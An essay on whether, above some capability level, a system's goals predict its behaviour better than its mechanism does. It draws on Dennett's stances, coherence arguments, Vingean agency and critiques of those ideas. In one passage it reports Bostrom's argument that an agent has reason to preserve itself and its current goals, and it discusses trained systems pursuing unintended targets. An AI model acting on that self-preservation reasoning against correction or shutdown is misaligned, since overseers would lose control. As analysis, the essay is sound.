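# Is there a capability threshold above which a system's goals predict it better than its mechanism?

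## Two ways to predict a system, and what a threshold between them would be

There are two broad ways to predict what a system will do. One is to work from its mechanism, by examining its parts, program or current internal state and calculating what follows. The other is to work from its goal, by assuming that the system tends to bring about some outcome and asking what would bring it about from the current situation. Both work for a thermostat. Someone who knows the wiring can trace how a cooling metal strip bends until it closes a switch. Someone who knows only that the device keeps the room at 20 degrees can still predict that the heating will come on after a window opens.

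Philosophers of mind have argued since the early 1970s about when the second way is legitimate. AI safety researchers have since taken up the question, partly because they want to reason about machines whose mechanisms can't be inspected because they haven't been built yet. Some hold that once a system is capable enough, its goals predict its behaviour better than its mechanism does.

### Dennett's chess computer

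The standard form of the distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971). He imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. The player can adopt any of three "stances", each requiring different knowledge.

An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's output from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the input energies through the circuits until a piece of type strikes the paper. This would work in principle, but Dennett calls it a pointless and herculean labour because the number of variables would overwhelm any calculator. Only the physical stance can predict breakdowns, such as those caused by a flood, because it doesn't assume that the machine is in working order.

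The design stance needs less information. An opponent who knows the program can work out its move by following the instructions by hand, provided that nothing breaks. The opponent can do this at several levels of detail, treating the smallest working parts as transistors and switches, as multipliers and dividers, or as whole modules that generate strategies and test their consequences.

The intentional stance ignores how the machine works inside. The opponent predicts its move by working out the most rational one, given the machine's goals, the rules and position, and the information (or misinformation) the machine has. This assumes that the machine works as its designers intended and that the design is optimal. A flaw in the program therefore makes the prediction wrong, whereas a design-stance prediction would include the flaw's effects.

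The intentional stance requires knowledge and skill from the observer. Dennett lists several ways it can fail to predict a chess machine, even one that plays well. The opponent may not know what information the machine has, such as whether it has registered the opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. The machine's goals and information may not single out one best move. Or the opponent may be worse at chess than the machine and unable to find the move it will find. In chess, the observer at least knows the machine's goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts animals, whose drives observers can guess fairly safely (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), with language models, whose goals and beliefs are both uncertain. An observer who knows an animal's goals can infer its beliefs from its actions, but an observer of a language model often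 knows neither its goals nor its beliefs well enough to infer the other.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to view from the design stance, so the best hope of beating one was to treat it like an intelligent human opponent. Those programs were far weaker than the best human players. For a human at the board, the switch from program to goals therefore came at a modest level of chess, because tracing the program had become hopeless. Dennett's general rule is that the intentional stance is worth using when the forecaster has reason to suppose that the design is optimal and doubts that prediction from the design or the physics is practical. The first condition is about the system, but the second depends at least as much on the forecaster. Much of the later dispute is about whether rising capability is enough to satisfy both.

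### Sorting the stances

Mechanism-based prediction means forecasting a system's behavior from its parts, program or internal state, by calculation or by running a copy. Objective-based prediction means forecasting its behavior by assuming that it pursues a stated goal well, given what it can know. The physical stance is a kind of mechanism-based prediction, and the intentional stance is a kind of objective-based prediction.

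The design stance is harder to classify because it describes parts by what they are for. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* that Dennett's writings contain two versions of it. In one, the forecaster only assigns functions to the parts and assumes that each part performs its own. In the other, the forecaster also supposes that a rational designer chose those functions and reconstructs the designer's reasons, which implicitly brings in the intentional stance. A forecast can be sorted by what the forecaster reasons from. An opponent who steps through the program is predicting from the mechanism, even if the description mentions functions, whereas one who expects a winning move because the programmers wanted a machine that wins is predicting from an objective.

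The definition of mechanism-based prediction includes running a copy of the system because this takes no understanding of how the system works. Anyone with a duplicate of the chess computer and enough time can learn its next move. Some processes are computationally irreducible, which means that no method of finding their exact outcome takes much less computation than running them.

### What "better" means

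One forecast can be better than another by being more accurate for the same effort, or by taking less effort for the same accuracy. Effort here includes time, computation, and the work of finding out whatever the method requires. Dennett's forecaster cares about both accuracy and effort. Vermaas and colleagues describe this forecaster as moving from the physical stance towards the intentional stance for efficiency, and back towards the physical stance for accuracy when the predictions go wrong.

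These two readings of "better" can disagree about the same system. Take some invented figures. A chess program spends ten minutes on each move, and a forecaster owns an identical machine, which reveals nothing until it finishes and then gives the move with certainty. Working from the goal instead, the forecaster names the right move half the time after one minute of thought, and six times in ten after an hour. If the forecaster has one minute, the goal wins on accuracy. If the forecaster needs to be right 95 percent of the time, the copy wins on cost, because no amount of thinking about good chess gets there. Neither the program nor the question has changed, only what the forecaster holds fixed. And a forecaster who holds neither fixed, choosing between a one-minute guess and a ten-minute certainty, gets no answer from either reading without first deciding what a minute of computing is worth.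 (Formal treatments put the two on one scale by counting a model's length and errors in bits and setting a price on computation.)

Whichever reading one adopts, predictions from a system's goals have to be compared with predictions from its mechanism. We can predict a lectern very well by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* reports that Dennett answered this objection by requiring that the intentional stance be necessary for predicting the system reliably and in volume. The physical stance predicts the lectern just as well, so the lectern doesn't meet this requirement.

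The crossover is the point at which a given predictor can answer a given question about a system better from the system's objective than from its mechanism. The predictor is a person or machine with limited knowledge, time and computing power.

### Capability and near-optimality

A system's capability is how much it can achieve across a range of objectives and circumstances. A system is near-optimal for a stated objective if it achieves almost as much of it as the best possible behaviour would. People often confuse the two, but a system can be near-optimal without being very capable. A noughts-and-crosses program that never loses is optimal at its game and can do almost nothing else. A modern chess program is much more capable, though it may still fall short of perfect play. Near-optimality also does not guarantee that a system's goals predict it better than its mechanism does, since anyone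 can look up the noughts-and-crosses program's next move in a small table.

Nor does a goal need near-optimal pursuit in order to be informative. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. They build a model of a mouse that seeks the cheese with some level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, choose the level that fits the observed behaviour best, and ask how much better this model predicts the mouse than a coin toss does. If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability *p*, the score (in natural-log units) works out as

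ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

A mouse that moves at random, and so goes for the cheese 50 percent of the time, scores 0. The score is 0.19 if it goes for the cheese 80 percent of the time, 0.37 at 90 percent, and 0.69 at 100 percent. Going from 90 to 100 percent therefore raises the score more than going from 50 to 80 percent. In this small case, the goal helps predict the mouse's behavior even when the mouse is far from perfectly reliable, and helps much more as it gets close to perfect.

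A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because "it is optimising for or against cheese" predicts it perfectly, even though the mouse is hopeless at getting cheese. How well a goal predicts a system is therefore different from how capable the system is, and anyone who proposes a capability threshold has to argue for a connection between the two. Defining capability as predictability from goals would make the threshold true by definition, and therefore useless.

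### What a principled threshold would require

A capability threshold is a crossover that occurs at the same level of the system's capability no matter who is predicting or what they ask. Such a threshold would be principled only if four conditions were met.

(a) The threshold lies on a scale of the system's capability, not its complexity. A program full of redundant code can be impossible to trace and still play terrible chess. If the crossover depends on how hard the mechanism is to follow, then capability matters only to the extent that capable systems happen to be hard to follow.

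(b) The threshold is the same for all reasonable questions. Someone playing against a chess machine might ask who will win, what the next move will be, or how long the machine will take to make it. The requirement would fail if it also covered the temperature of the processor, which no goal in chess predicts. A defender of the threshold may fairly restrict the list to questions about behaviour that bears on the objective, but not to just those that goals happen to answer well.

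(c) The threshold is the same for all predictors. Dennett remarks that one person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. A threshold would have to hold for someone with the source code and a faster computer as well as for someone with only a board.

(d) Something other than convention fixes it. Growing up is a real change, but legislators chose eighteen as the age of legal adulthood. If the crossover moves whenever someone changes the required accuracy or the price of computing time, its location is also a convention. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a firmer basis. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and he doubts that physiology would find anything common to those episodes that it would not also find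 in behaviour unrelated to food. The goal then identifies something the episodes really have in common, which the mechanical description leaves out and which does not depend on forecasters' choices.

A crossover can exist without meeting all four. Each pairing of predictor and question might have its own definite crossover, with the crossovers scattered over the whole range of capability. We could then ask where a particular crossover lies, but there would be no single threshold to find.

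The advantage of predicting from goals could change sharply or gradually as capability increases. At a sharp threshold, it would jump within a narrow band of capability. In a gradual change, it would grow steadily and still pass zero somewhere, but nothing else would mark that point. This matters for (c) and (d), because forecasters with different standards and budgets would place a sharp crossover at nearly the same level of capability but a gradual one at widely different levels. The mouse's score rises gradually, but it compares the goal with chance rather than with a prediction from mechanism, so it cannot show where a crossover lies. A well-known argument that capable systems will come to look goal-directed also fits a gradual change better than a sharp one. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains that an entity with inconsistent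 preferences is liable to lose things it values, and concludes that this puts some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent but does not require it to.

### Whether the system "really" has goals

None of this depends on whether the chess computer really wants to win. Dennett argued in 1971 that the calculation comes out the same whether the forecaster speaks of beliefs and desires or of an information store and goal specifications. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) illustrates how little the vocabulary commits anyone to, using two robots that Dennett imagined as copies of a woman called Mary. One works internally as she does, while the other produces the same actions with a quite different computational strategy. Ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to the robots predicts the actions of both equally well, although the second robot's delays and errors may not match hers.

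Philosophers disagree on what successful prediction shows about a system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, roughly as the success of gravitational explanations is evidence for gravity. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes goal-directedness to indicate only how well a formal model fits a system, and denies that it is an objective measure. Neither view settles whether there is a capability threshold for prediction.

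There are three main positions on the prediction question. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that a threshold exists because strong enough optimisation removes every significant inconsistency that humans could have predicted, so above some level of capability people should reason about a system as a coherent pursuer of goals. Others, including jbkjr (2021) in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, follow Dennett's later defence of the intentional stance and treat agency as relative to an observer. This suggests that there is no single threshold, because the point at which goals predict better than mechanism depends on the question, the predictor's computing power and how hard the system is to simulate. A third group distrusts goals at any level of capability because, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah said in reply to jbkjr, a goal that fits everything a system has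 done so far does not by itself justify predictions about what it will do in circumstances unlike any that observers have seen.

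## The case for a capability threshold

Anyone who plays chess against Stockfish 17, a program far stronger than any human, can easily predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent researchers who warn about advanced AI, use this example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue more generally that as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goal.

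This can look paradoxical, since the result of a chess game follows from the moves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the rules allow a vast number of games and that no human can see all the consequences. A spectator who sees a stronger player make a surprising move therefore learns something about what the rules imply, and should think that player more likely to win. This state of mind is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds smarter than one's own. For example, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, couldn't say where it would move but knew that it would try to win.

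Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they built it to win at chess. A defender of the threshold also has to explain why a powerful system that nobody built around a goal would behave as if it had a consistent one. One explanation is that inconsistency is wasteful, and another is that hard tasks require persistence.

### Why waste should disappear

Arbital's argument from waste starts with a traveller whose preferences are circular. The traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a preferred city. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller rides to San Francisco, then San Jose, then back to Berkeley, spending $150 to end up in the same place. With $1,000, the traveller could take twenty rides and would finish in San Jose with no money.

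No fixed set of values for the cities produces this behaviour. Suppose that being in each city is worth some number of dollars to the traveller, written *B*, *F* and *J*. Willingness to pay for the three rides requires

*F* − 50 ≥ *B*,  *J* − 50 ≥ *F*,  *B* − 50 ≥ *J*.

Adding these up gives −150 ≥ 0, which is false. The example assumes that the traveller consistently values money, or something that money buys. Otherwise there would be no basis for calling the trip a loss.

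The Allais paradox, a pattern economists find in people's choices between gambles, is a subtler case. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a 90 percent chance of getting nothing. Arbital describes a hypothetical switch that determines which gamble of the second pair a person will get. The person pays a cent to move it from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million one. A first die roll then determines whether they stay in the running. If they do, they face the original choice between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back. Whatever the dice show, they end up with less money than if they had left the switch alone.

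Many processes would tend to remove losses like these. The agent or its programmers may notice that it is wasting money and change its behaviour. Training that rewards success will reinforce behaviour that avoids the losses. None of this requires knowledge of decision theory, as long as individual losses can be detected. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes the same pressure as incentives acting on the agent, on whatever process produces it, and on agents competing with each other.

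Complete consistency is still out of reach, because it would take too much computation. Suppose someone asks an advanced agent how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and it answers 30 percent. They then ask how likely it is that the statement and a helpful lemma are *both* true. Because the lemma suggests a route to a proof, the agent answers 60 percent. Two statements can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, so anyone who compared the answers would see an inconsistency.

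Arbital therefore makes a weaker claim, that humans will not be able to predict any specific, large inconsistency in advance. If humans can easily work out beforehand that the agent will make a mistake, the agent can work it out too and avoid it. And if the mistake is big enough for humans to care about, it probably harms the agent's goals enough to be worth avoiding. Arbital concludes that people who can't name a mistake in advance should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. It notes that this last step is implicit and that no relevant case is known in which the step fails, though there could be one.

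The page lists other gaps. Some predictable inconsistencies might do the agent no harm, so it would have no reason to use any computing power to remove them. A training process might be strong enough to produce a very capable system but always miss one kind of inconsistency, although the agent's self-improvement would also have to leave it in place. There are so many possible designs for minds that the argument probably fails for some highly optimised ones. There may also be a better theory of rational choice than the current one, and an agent that followed it would look inconsistent to us. Developers might also get a powerful system by applying a lot of computing power to a fixed set of algorithms while preventing the system from modifying itself or building other agents. Given these gaps, Arbital advises developers not to base a safety plan on the assumption of coherence unless they have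 further safeguards.

### Agents that outstrip an observer

The coherence argument is about a relation between an agent and the person trying to predict it, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines more exactly. An agent is "efficient" relative to you, within some domain, if its beliefs and plans there never contain a real error that you can systematically predict. A superintelligence may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if you could predict that its estimate would be 10 percent too high, it could use your reasoning to correct it. Its plans also always do at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best plan you can think of.

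The closest familiar example of efficient beliefs is the price of heavily traded shares. These prices often turn out to have been wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say beforehand whether they are too high or too low. Companies are a counterexample for plans, since a firm's share price often jumps when it abandons a policy that outsiders had recognised as a mistake for years. A chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, who should assume that any odd-looking move is better than it looks. Arbital makes an exception for a grandmaster with hours to study the position, so the same program can be efficient relative to one person but not another.

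The AI researcher Abram Demski bases a notion of agency, "Vingean agency", on this relation. In this account, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as effectively as his own best plan would. He can't work out what she will do, because her plan may depend on things he doesn't know. He can only work out which outcomes would serve her goals and expect those.

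Bob hardly needs to track Alice's beliefs separately to make this forecast. Dennett's intentional stance predicts from beliefs and desires together, but Bob doesn't think Alice is mistaken about anything, so his best guess at what she believes is what he believes himself. If he knows she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese to the left.

Demski puts this case at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, an Alice whose behaviour is so simple that Bob can predict it completely. In the middle, each knows things the other doesn't, and Bob does gain from keeping track of her beliefs. For example, if he saw someone move the cheese behind her back, he should expect her to go to the old spot.

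Now suppose that Bob learns more about the world and gets better at calculating, until he can work out each of Alice's steps. Her Vingean agency disappears, although she hasn't changed. Similarly, someone who understands how ants find the food in a kitchen can trace the process, and so sees very little agency of this kind in them. But even that person will usually find it easier to assume that the ants will find the food than to trace how they do it.

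To predict Alice from her goals, Bob needs to know what they are and have evidence that she is good at reaching them. His ignorance isn't enough, because a system can also baffle people by searching among options that humans handle badly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that such a system could be less competent than a human overall, so Bob would have no particular reason to expect it to get what it wanted.

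### Why hard tasks might require wanting

In 2023 AI systems were bad at long projects, such as large new engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and they showed little behaviour that looked like wanting anything. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that these were more or less the same fact. Long plans run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that changed targets at every obstacle would rarely reach its original one, so a system that reliably completes long projects must keep returning to some target.

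Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about the system's inner states. We don't think a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might well start talking about its goals. Soares thinks it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to succeed at long projects without showing more of this behaviour.

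The 2025 book and its supplements give the fullest later statement of the view. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Two minds that start with the same information will tend to agree more as they get better at predicting, because there is only one reality to check their forecasts against. But two equally skilled minds can steer towards different outcomes, like generals on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind that works well can be described by what it predicts and what it steers towards, plus some inefficiencies.

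They support this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. In their rough summary, anything that pursues some outcomes over others must either be inefficient or be well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function, which measures how much better one outcome is than another. They illustrate inefficiency with Aesop's fox, which leaps for some grapes, fails, and declares them sour. Suppose a rabbit later offers to fetch the grapes for a trivial price and the fox refuses. The fox has either missed a bargain, if it wanted the grapes, or wasted energy jumping, if it didn't.

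*There are no coherence theorems* objects to this use of the theorem. The theorem derives a utility function from conditions on an agent's preferences, and it contains nothing about inefficiency or exploitation. Separate arguments, like the taxi loop, are needed to show that an agent will lose out by violating the conditions, so the theorem can't independently support those arguments.

Soares also claims that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on, which limits how useful the theory is for forecasting. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to spread their genes. When humans invented birth control, it became clear that they had been pursuing things like good meals and the admiration of friends, which had until then coincided with spreading their genes. An observer may therefore be able to infer from a system's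 success at long tasks that it has some goal, but not which one.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, offers a partial solution to this problem. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so an observer can predict them without knowing the final goal. An agent with plans for the future usually has a reason to go on existing and to keep its present goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But it might change its goals to win the trust of trading partners, for example, or because part of them takes too many resources to store.

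An AI may have other goals besides the one we have correctly identified. In a later review of Soares's essay, a reader points out that an AI, like a person, could want both to complete a long project and to act with integrity, and that it might put integrity first when the two conflict. Predictions based on the project alone would then be wrong in just those cases.

### What unforeseeable mistakes leave open

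Suppose that a chess program chooses an inferior move in three positions out of ten, and that an ordinary player can't predict which positions or which moves. Since the player can't foresee any of the program's mistakes, Arbital's argument implies that the player should reason as if it made none. But a forecaster who knew the best move in every position would still be wrong about the program's move three times in ten, while someone with a copy of the program and time to run it would be right every time. An agent may therefore make many mistakes, or large ones, even if nobody can foresee them.

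As a defender can point out, the ordinary player has nothing better to go on than the assumption of good play. This matters because a crossover is about which forecast is better for a given predictor. But the player is in this position only because they have no copy of the program and can't trace it. Under the coherence argument, the agent can work out whatever a human can work out with little computation, but running the agent takes a lot. A person who did run a copy might watch it take the circular taxi ride before the original set off. The argument therefore supports an assumption to use when a capable system's mechanism is already out of reach, but it doesn't show that goals predict the system better than its mechanism does.

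An observer can also predict little from coherence alone. A chess program that always tries to get itself checkmated is as coherent as one that tries to win, so a spectator who knows only that a program is strong and coherent can't say how its next game will end. In the Stockfish example, nearly all of the information comes from knowing the goal, which the coherence argument doesn't provide.

Knowing a system's goal mostly helps people rule out actions. Arbital gives the example of an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If people expect plan X to yield fewer paperclips than plan Y, they should predict that the AI won't follow X. If it does, either Y had a hidden flaw or X was better than it looked. How much people can rule out depends on how well they can compare the plans, and they should trust their comparisons less the more capable the AI is relative to them. Greater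 capability therefore makes forecasts of the AI's success more reliable but forecasts of its exact actions less informative. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this when they say that moves get harder to predict as destinations get easier to predict, but it means that greater capability doesn't favour prediction from goals on every question.

### Whether behaviour can be incoherent

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) challenges an earlier part of the argument, the idea of coherence. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, coherence is a property of an agent's preferences at a single moment, among outcomes only one of which can happen. Arbital's argument requires a kind of coherence that observers could find, or fail to find, in an agent's behaviour over time. Ngo considers two ways to define it and thinks neither works.

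One is to treat each outcome as the state of the whole world at an instant. Each state *s* has a fixed value *v*(*s*), and its total worth *U*(*s*) also includes what the agent can expect to get from there by acting as well as possible:

*U*(*s*) = *v*(*s*) + max E[*U*(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state, E stands for the expected value, and the maximum is over the actions available. An agent's behaviour is coherent if there is some assignment of values for which it has always chosen the best action.

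The taxi loop can pass this test, even though the traveller pays $150 to go from Berkeley to Berkeley. The traveller who comes back is older and remembers the journey, so the world is in a different state, which we can call *B*′. The last of the three inequalities becomes *B*′ − 50 ≥ *J*, and all three hold as long as *B*′ is worth at least $150 more than *B*. Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state of the world, so no series of choices can fail the test.

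The definition also leaves out goals that people have. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world in any single year can't show whether you have succeeded, because the records from earlier years may be missing or false. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

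Ngo's other definition treats each outcome as a complete history of the universe. This accommodates the book and the song, but it also makes every agent coherent, because some utility function always ranks highest the histories in which the agent did what it did. The traveller, for example, can be described as preferring histories that include going round in circles. Ngo was examining Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some goal. No theorem proves that agents must care about states rather than histories, and competition may not force them to. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* argues that agents with preferences about their own actions can in theory be arbitrarily competitive.

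Ngo proposes replacing formal coherence, as a predictor of what real agents will do, with an explicitly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the overall argument.

Others have replied by describing simple settings in which coherence does rule out some behaviour. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a world in which each action has one certain result and only the state at a fixed final time has any value. If all the final states are equally valuable, any behaviour is optimal, so the interesting cases are those in which their values differ. Suppose an agent steers to final state X when it could have reached Y, and from another starting point steers to Y when it could have reached X. No ranking that puts one above the other fits both choices. *Coherence of caches and agents*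 also looks for simple, nontrivial notions of coherence. These examples show that the concept isn't empty, but they fix in advance which outcomes count, and Ngo's complaint is that nothing fixes this in the real world.

A forecaster can partly answer the complaint by deciding which differences between situations matter. Ngo grants that if you refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later, he would consider your preferences inconsistent, even though your memory of refusing makes the two situations technically different. Someone who asks whether an agent will waste money on taxis has already decided that sunburn doesn't matter. If the description leaves out sunburn, the taxi loop is a mistake again and Arbital's argument applies. But whether the agent is coherent then depends partly on how the forecaster chooses to describe the situation.

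### An absolute threshold, a relative one, or a limit

The texts that support a capability threshold make claims of different strengths. An absolute threshold would be at the same level of capability for every predictor. A relative threshold is the point at which a system becomes more capable than a particular predictor. A limit result describes a perfectly efficient agent, so it doesn't guarantee anything about real agents.

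Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* has a category for absolute thresholds, which don't depend on where humans fall on the same scale. Its first example is consequentialism, or choosing actions for their expected consequences. *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says AIs need "a certain level of goal-directedness and general capability" to do certain tasks. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* quotes this and calls the reasoning coherent, but its author has very different intuitions about which tasks are needed and thinks neither side can explain the disagreement well. Soares's essay also leans towards an absolute threshold, as does *Resources for Chapter 3*, another of the book's supplements. The supplement says AIs that can do "sufficiently impressive things" can be expected to want things.

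These claims are all about when systems start to *behave* as if they had goals. They could all be true without there being a capability threshold for prediction, because none of them involves comparing forecasts from goals with forecasts from mechanism.

Soares and Yudkowsky also describe the change as gradual. *The Road to Wanting* begins with a thermostat that keeps a house between 70 and 74°F. If its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater forever. The next example is the digger wasps studied by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. When a wasp left a cricket outside her burrow and went in to inspect it, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She then dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. A beaver may be more flexible still,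 and can perhaps treat a leak as something to stop by whatever means work. Soares and Yudkowsky say that small amounts of planning are useful long before human-level thought, and that behaviour gets steadily more "wantlike" as planning improves. Their sequence doesn't identify a level at which goals would suddenly become the better guide.

Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent that met certain conditions perfectly would act exactly as if it were maximising a utility function. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no finite mind can be perfectly efficient, and the theorem doesn't establish how close a real system must come to the ideal before the description becomes useful, or how quickly greater capability brings it closer. Bostrom claims that predicting an agent from its instrumental reasons becomes more useful as its intelligence increases, because a more intelligent agent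 is more likely to recognise those reasons. This trend could hold without a threshold or a perfect agent.

The coherence argument, Vingean agency and the Stockfish example all support a relative threshold. Each depends on what some observer can't work out, so none of them gives a threshold that is the same for all predictors. Arbital comes closest to one by taking all of humanity as the observer. It calls an agent simply "efficient" if it is efficient relative to humanity in every domain. In a comment on that page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that reaching this point matters much, because neither the safety problem nor an AI's economic value seems to him to change in kind when a system becomes "smarter in every way". The reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defends it as something to expect given enough raw cognitive power.

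Even the capability level at which a system becomes efficient relative to all of humanity rises as the tools for predicting it improve. People who can run copies of an AI, or use other AIs to study it, can foresee mistakes they would otherwise miss.

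## The case that the crossover depends on who is predicting

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) tries to answer an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians who knew so much physics that they could predict people as easily as a good engineer predicts a thermostat. The Martians see swarms of subatomic particles where we see brokers and sell orders on Wall Street. They can work out days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to suppose that anybody wants anything.

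Dennett excluded the lectern by requiring that the intentional stance give us predictive power we couldn't get otherwise. The objection is that people meet this requirement when other people predict them, but not when the Martians do. A person would then have beliefs from our point of view and none from the Martians', which Dennett agrees would be intolerable. The objection is also a problem for the idea of a capability threshold. If we predict people best from their goals and the Martians predict the same people best from their particles, the crossover can't depend on people's capability alone.

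A milder version needs no Martians. Dennett notes that people with little mechanical aptitude find it handy to think of a thermostat as wanting the room to be warm, while engineers understand how it works and can do without this. Hochstein (2012), in *Minds, models and mechanisms*, recalls that people once commonly attributed intentions to wind, fire, rivers and mountains, and later learned to predict them much better without doing so. The rivers hadn't become any less capable. (Forecasts based on what a river wanted were probably never good, though, so the thermostat is the cleaner case.)

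### What the Martians would miss

Dennett replies that Martians who saw only particles would miss something real. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have moved and spoken in countless other ways, or someone else could have placed the order, and the market would have behaved the same way. All these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, and Dennett thinks we can only describe what they have in common by talking about what people believe and want.

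He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the braking at one junction that prevents a collision. If the Martian knew nothing of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic to it.

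In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) object that the contest proves less than it seems to. Suppose a human glances at a rugged slope, sees nothing for a rock to catch on, and predicts that the rock will roll past a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate forwards, one moment at a time, would find this prediction just as baffling, but nobody thinks the rock wants to reach the bottom. The Martian is baffled because it can't reason from a likely end state, and its bafflement doesn't show that the end state has to be somebody's goal.

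*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more careful account of what makes a pattern real. Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which made five black bars, and his program then added random noise, ranging from very little in one frame to so much in another that the bars disappeared. Describing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, giving the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can find it.

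With an efficient code, correcting the rule's errors takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong, and about 730 bits if one in four is wrong. If half the dots are wrong, the corrections take all 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing and there is no pattern. These numbers are the same for every observer. The pattern would still exist if the dots were rewritten as a string of base-16 digits, though someone who saw them in that form would probably not notice it.

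Dennett moves from dots to goals with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. But a large enough grid can contain a working computer, which could be playing chess against itself. Someone who realised this could predict what the grid will do by looking for White's best move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. This prediction would be riskier, because the program might play badly or debris might drift in and break the computer.

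The forecaster would also need a way to read clusters of cells as chess moves. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes judging whether a system really has a pattern by how difficult this translation is. If the system has the pattern, a short program can do the translation. This test ties the pattern more closely to the system than Dennett's does, though a short program can still be hard to find and slow to run.

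### Whether this makes the crossover objective

Dennett's reply is right about the pattern, because whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on who is looking. But the crossover is a comparison between two forecasts, and the Martian in the contest also forecasts correctly. The Martian doesn't know that the order would have had the same effect if the broker had moved differently, but with spare computing power it could discover this by calculating some of the alternatives. Recognising the pattern would save the Martian effort, which is an advantage only if its computing power is limited.

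Dennett acknowledges this trade-off in a footnote. He says that predictions from the physical stance trump those from the design stance, which trump those from the intentional stance, but that the more powerful stances usually require an unbearable amount of computation. How much is unbearable depends on who is predicting. Dennett describes two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but he works much harder for each bet. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets. Dennett says that the choice between such patterns may depend on how quickly we can spot the simple one, how dangerous errors are, and how much effort we can put into calculation.

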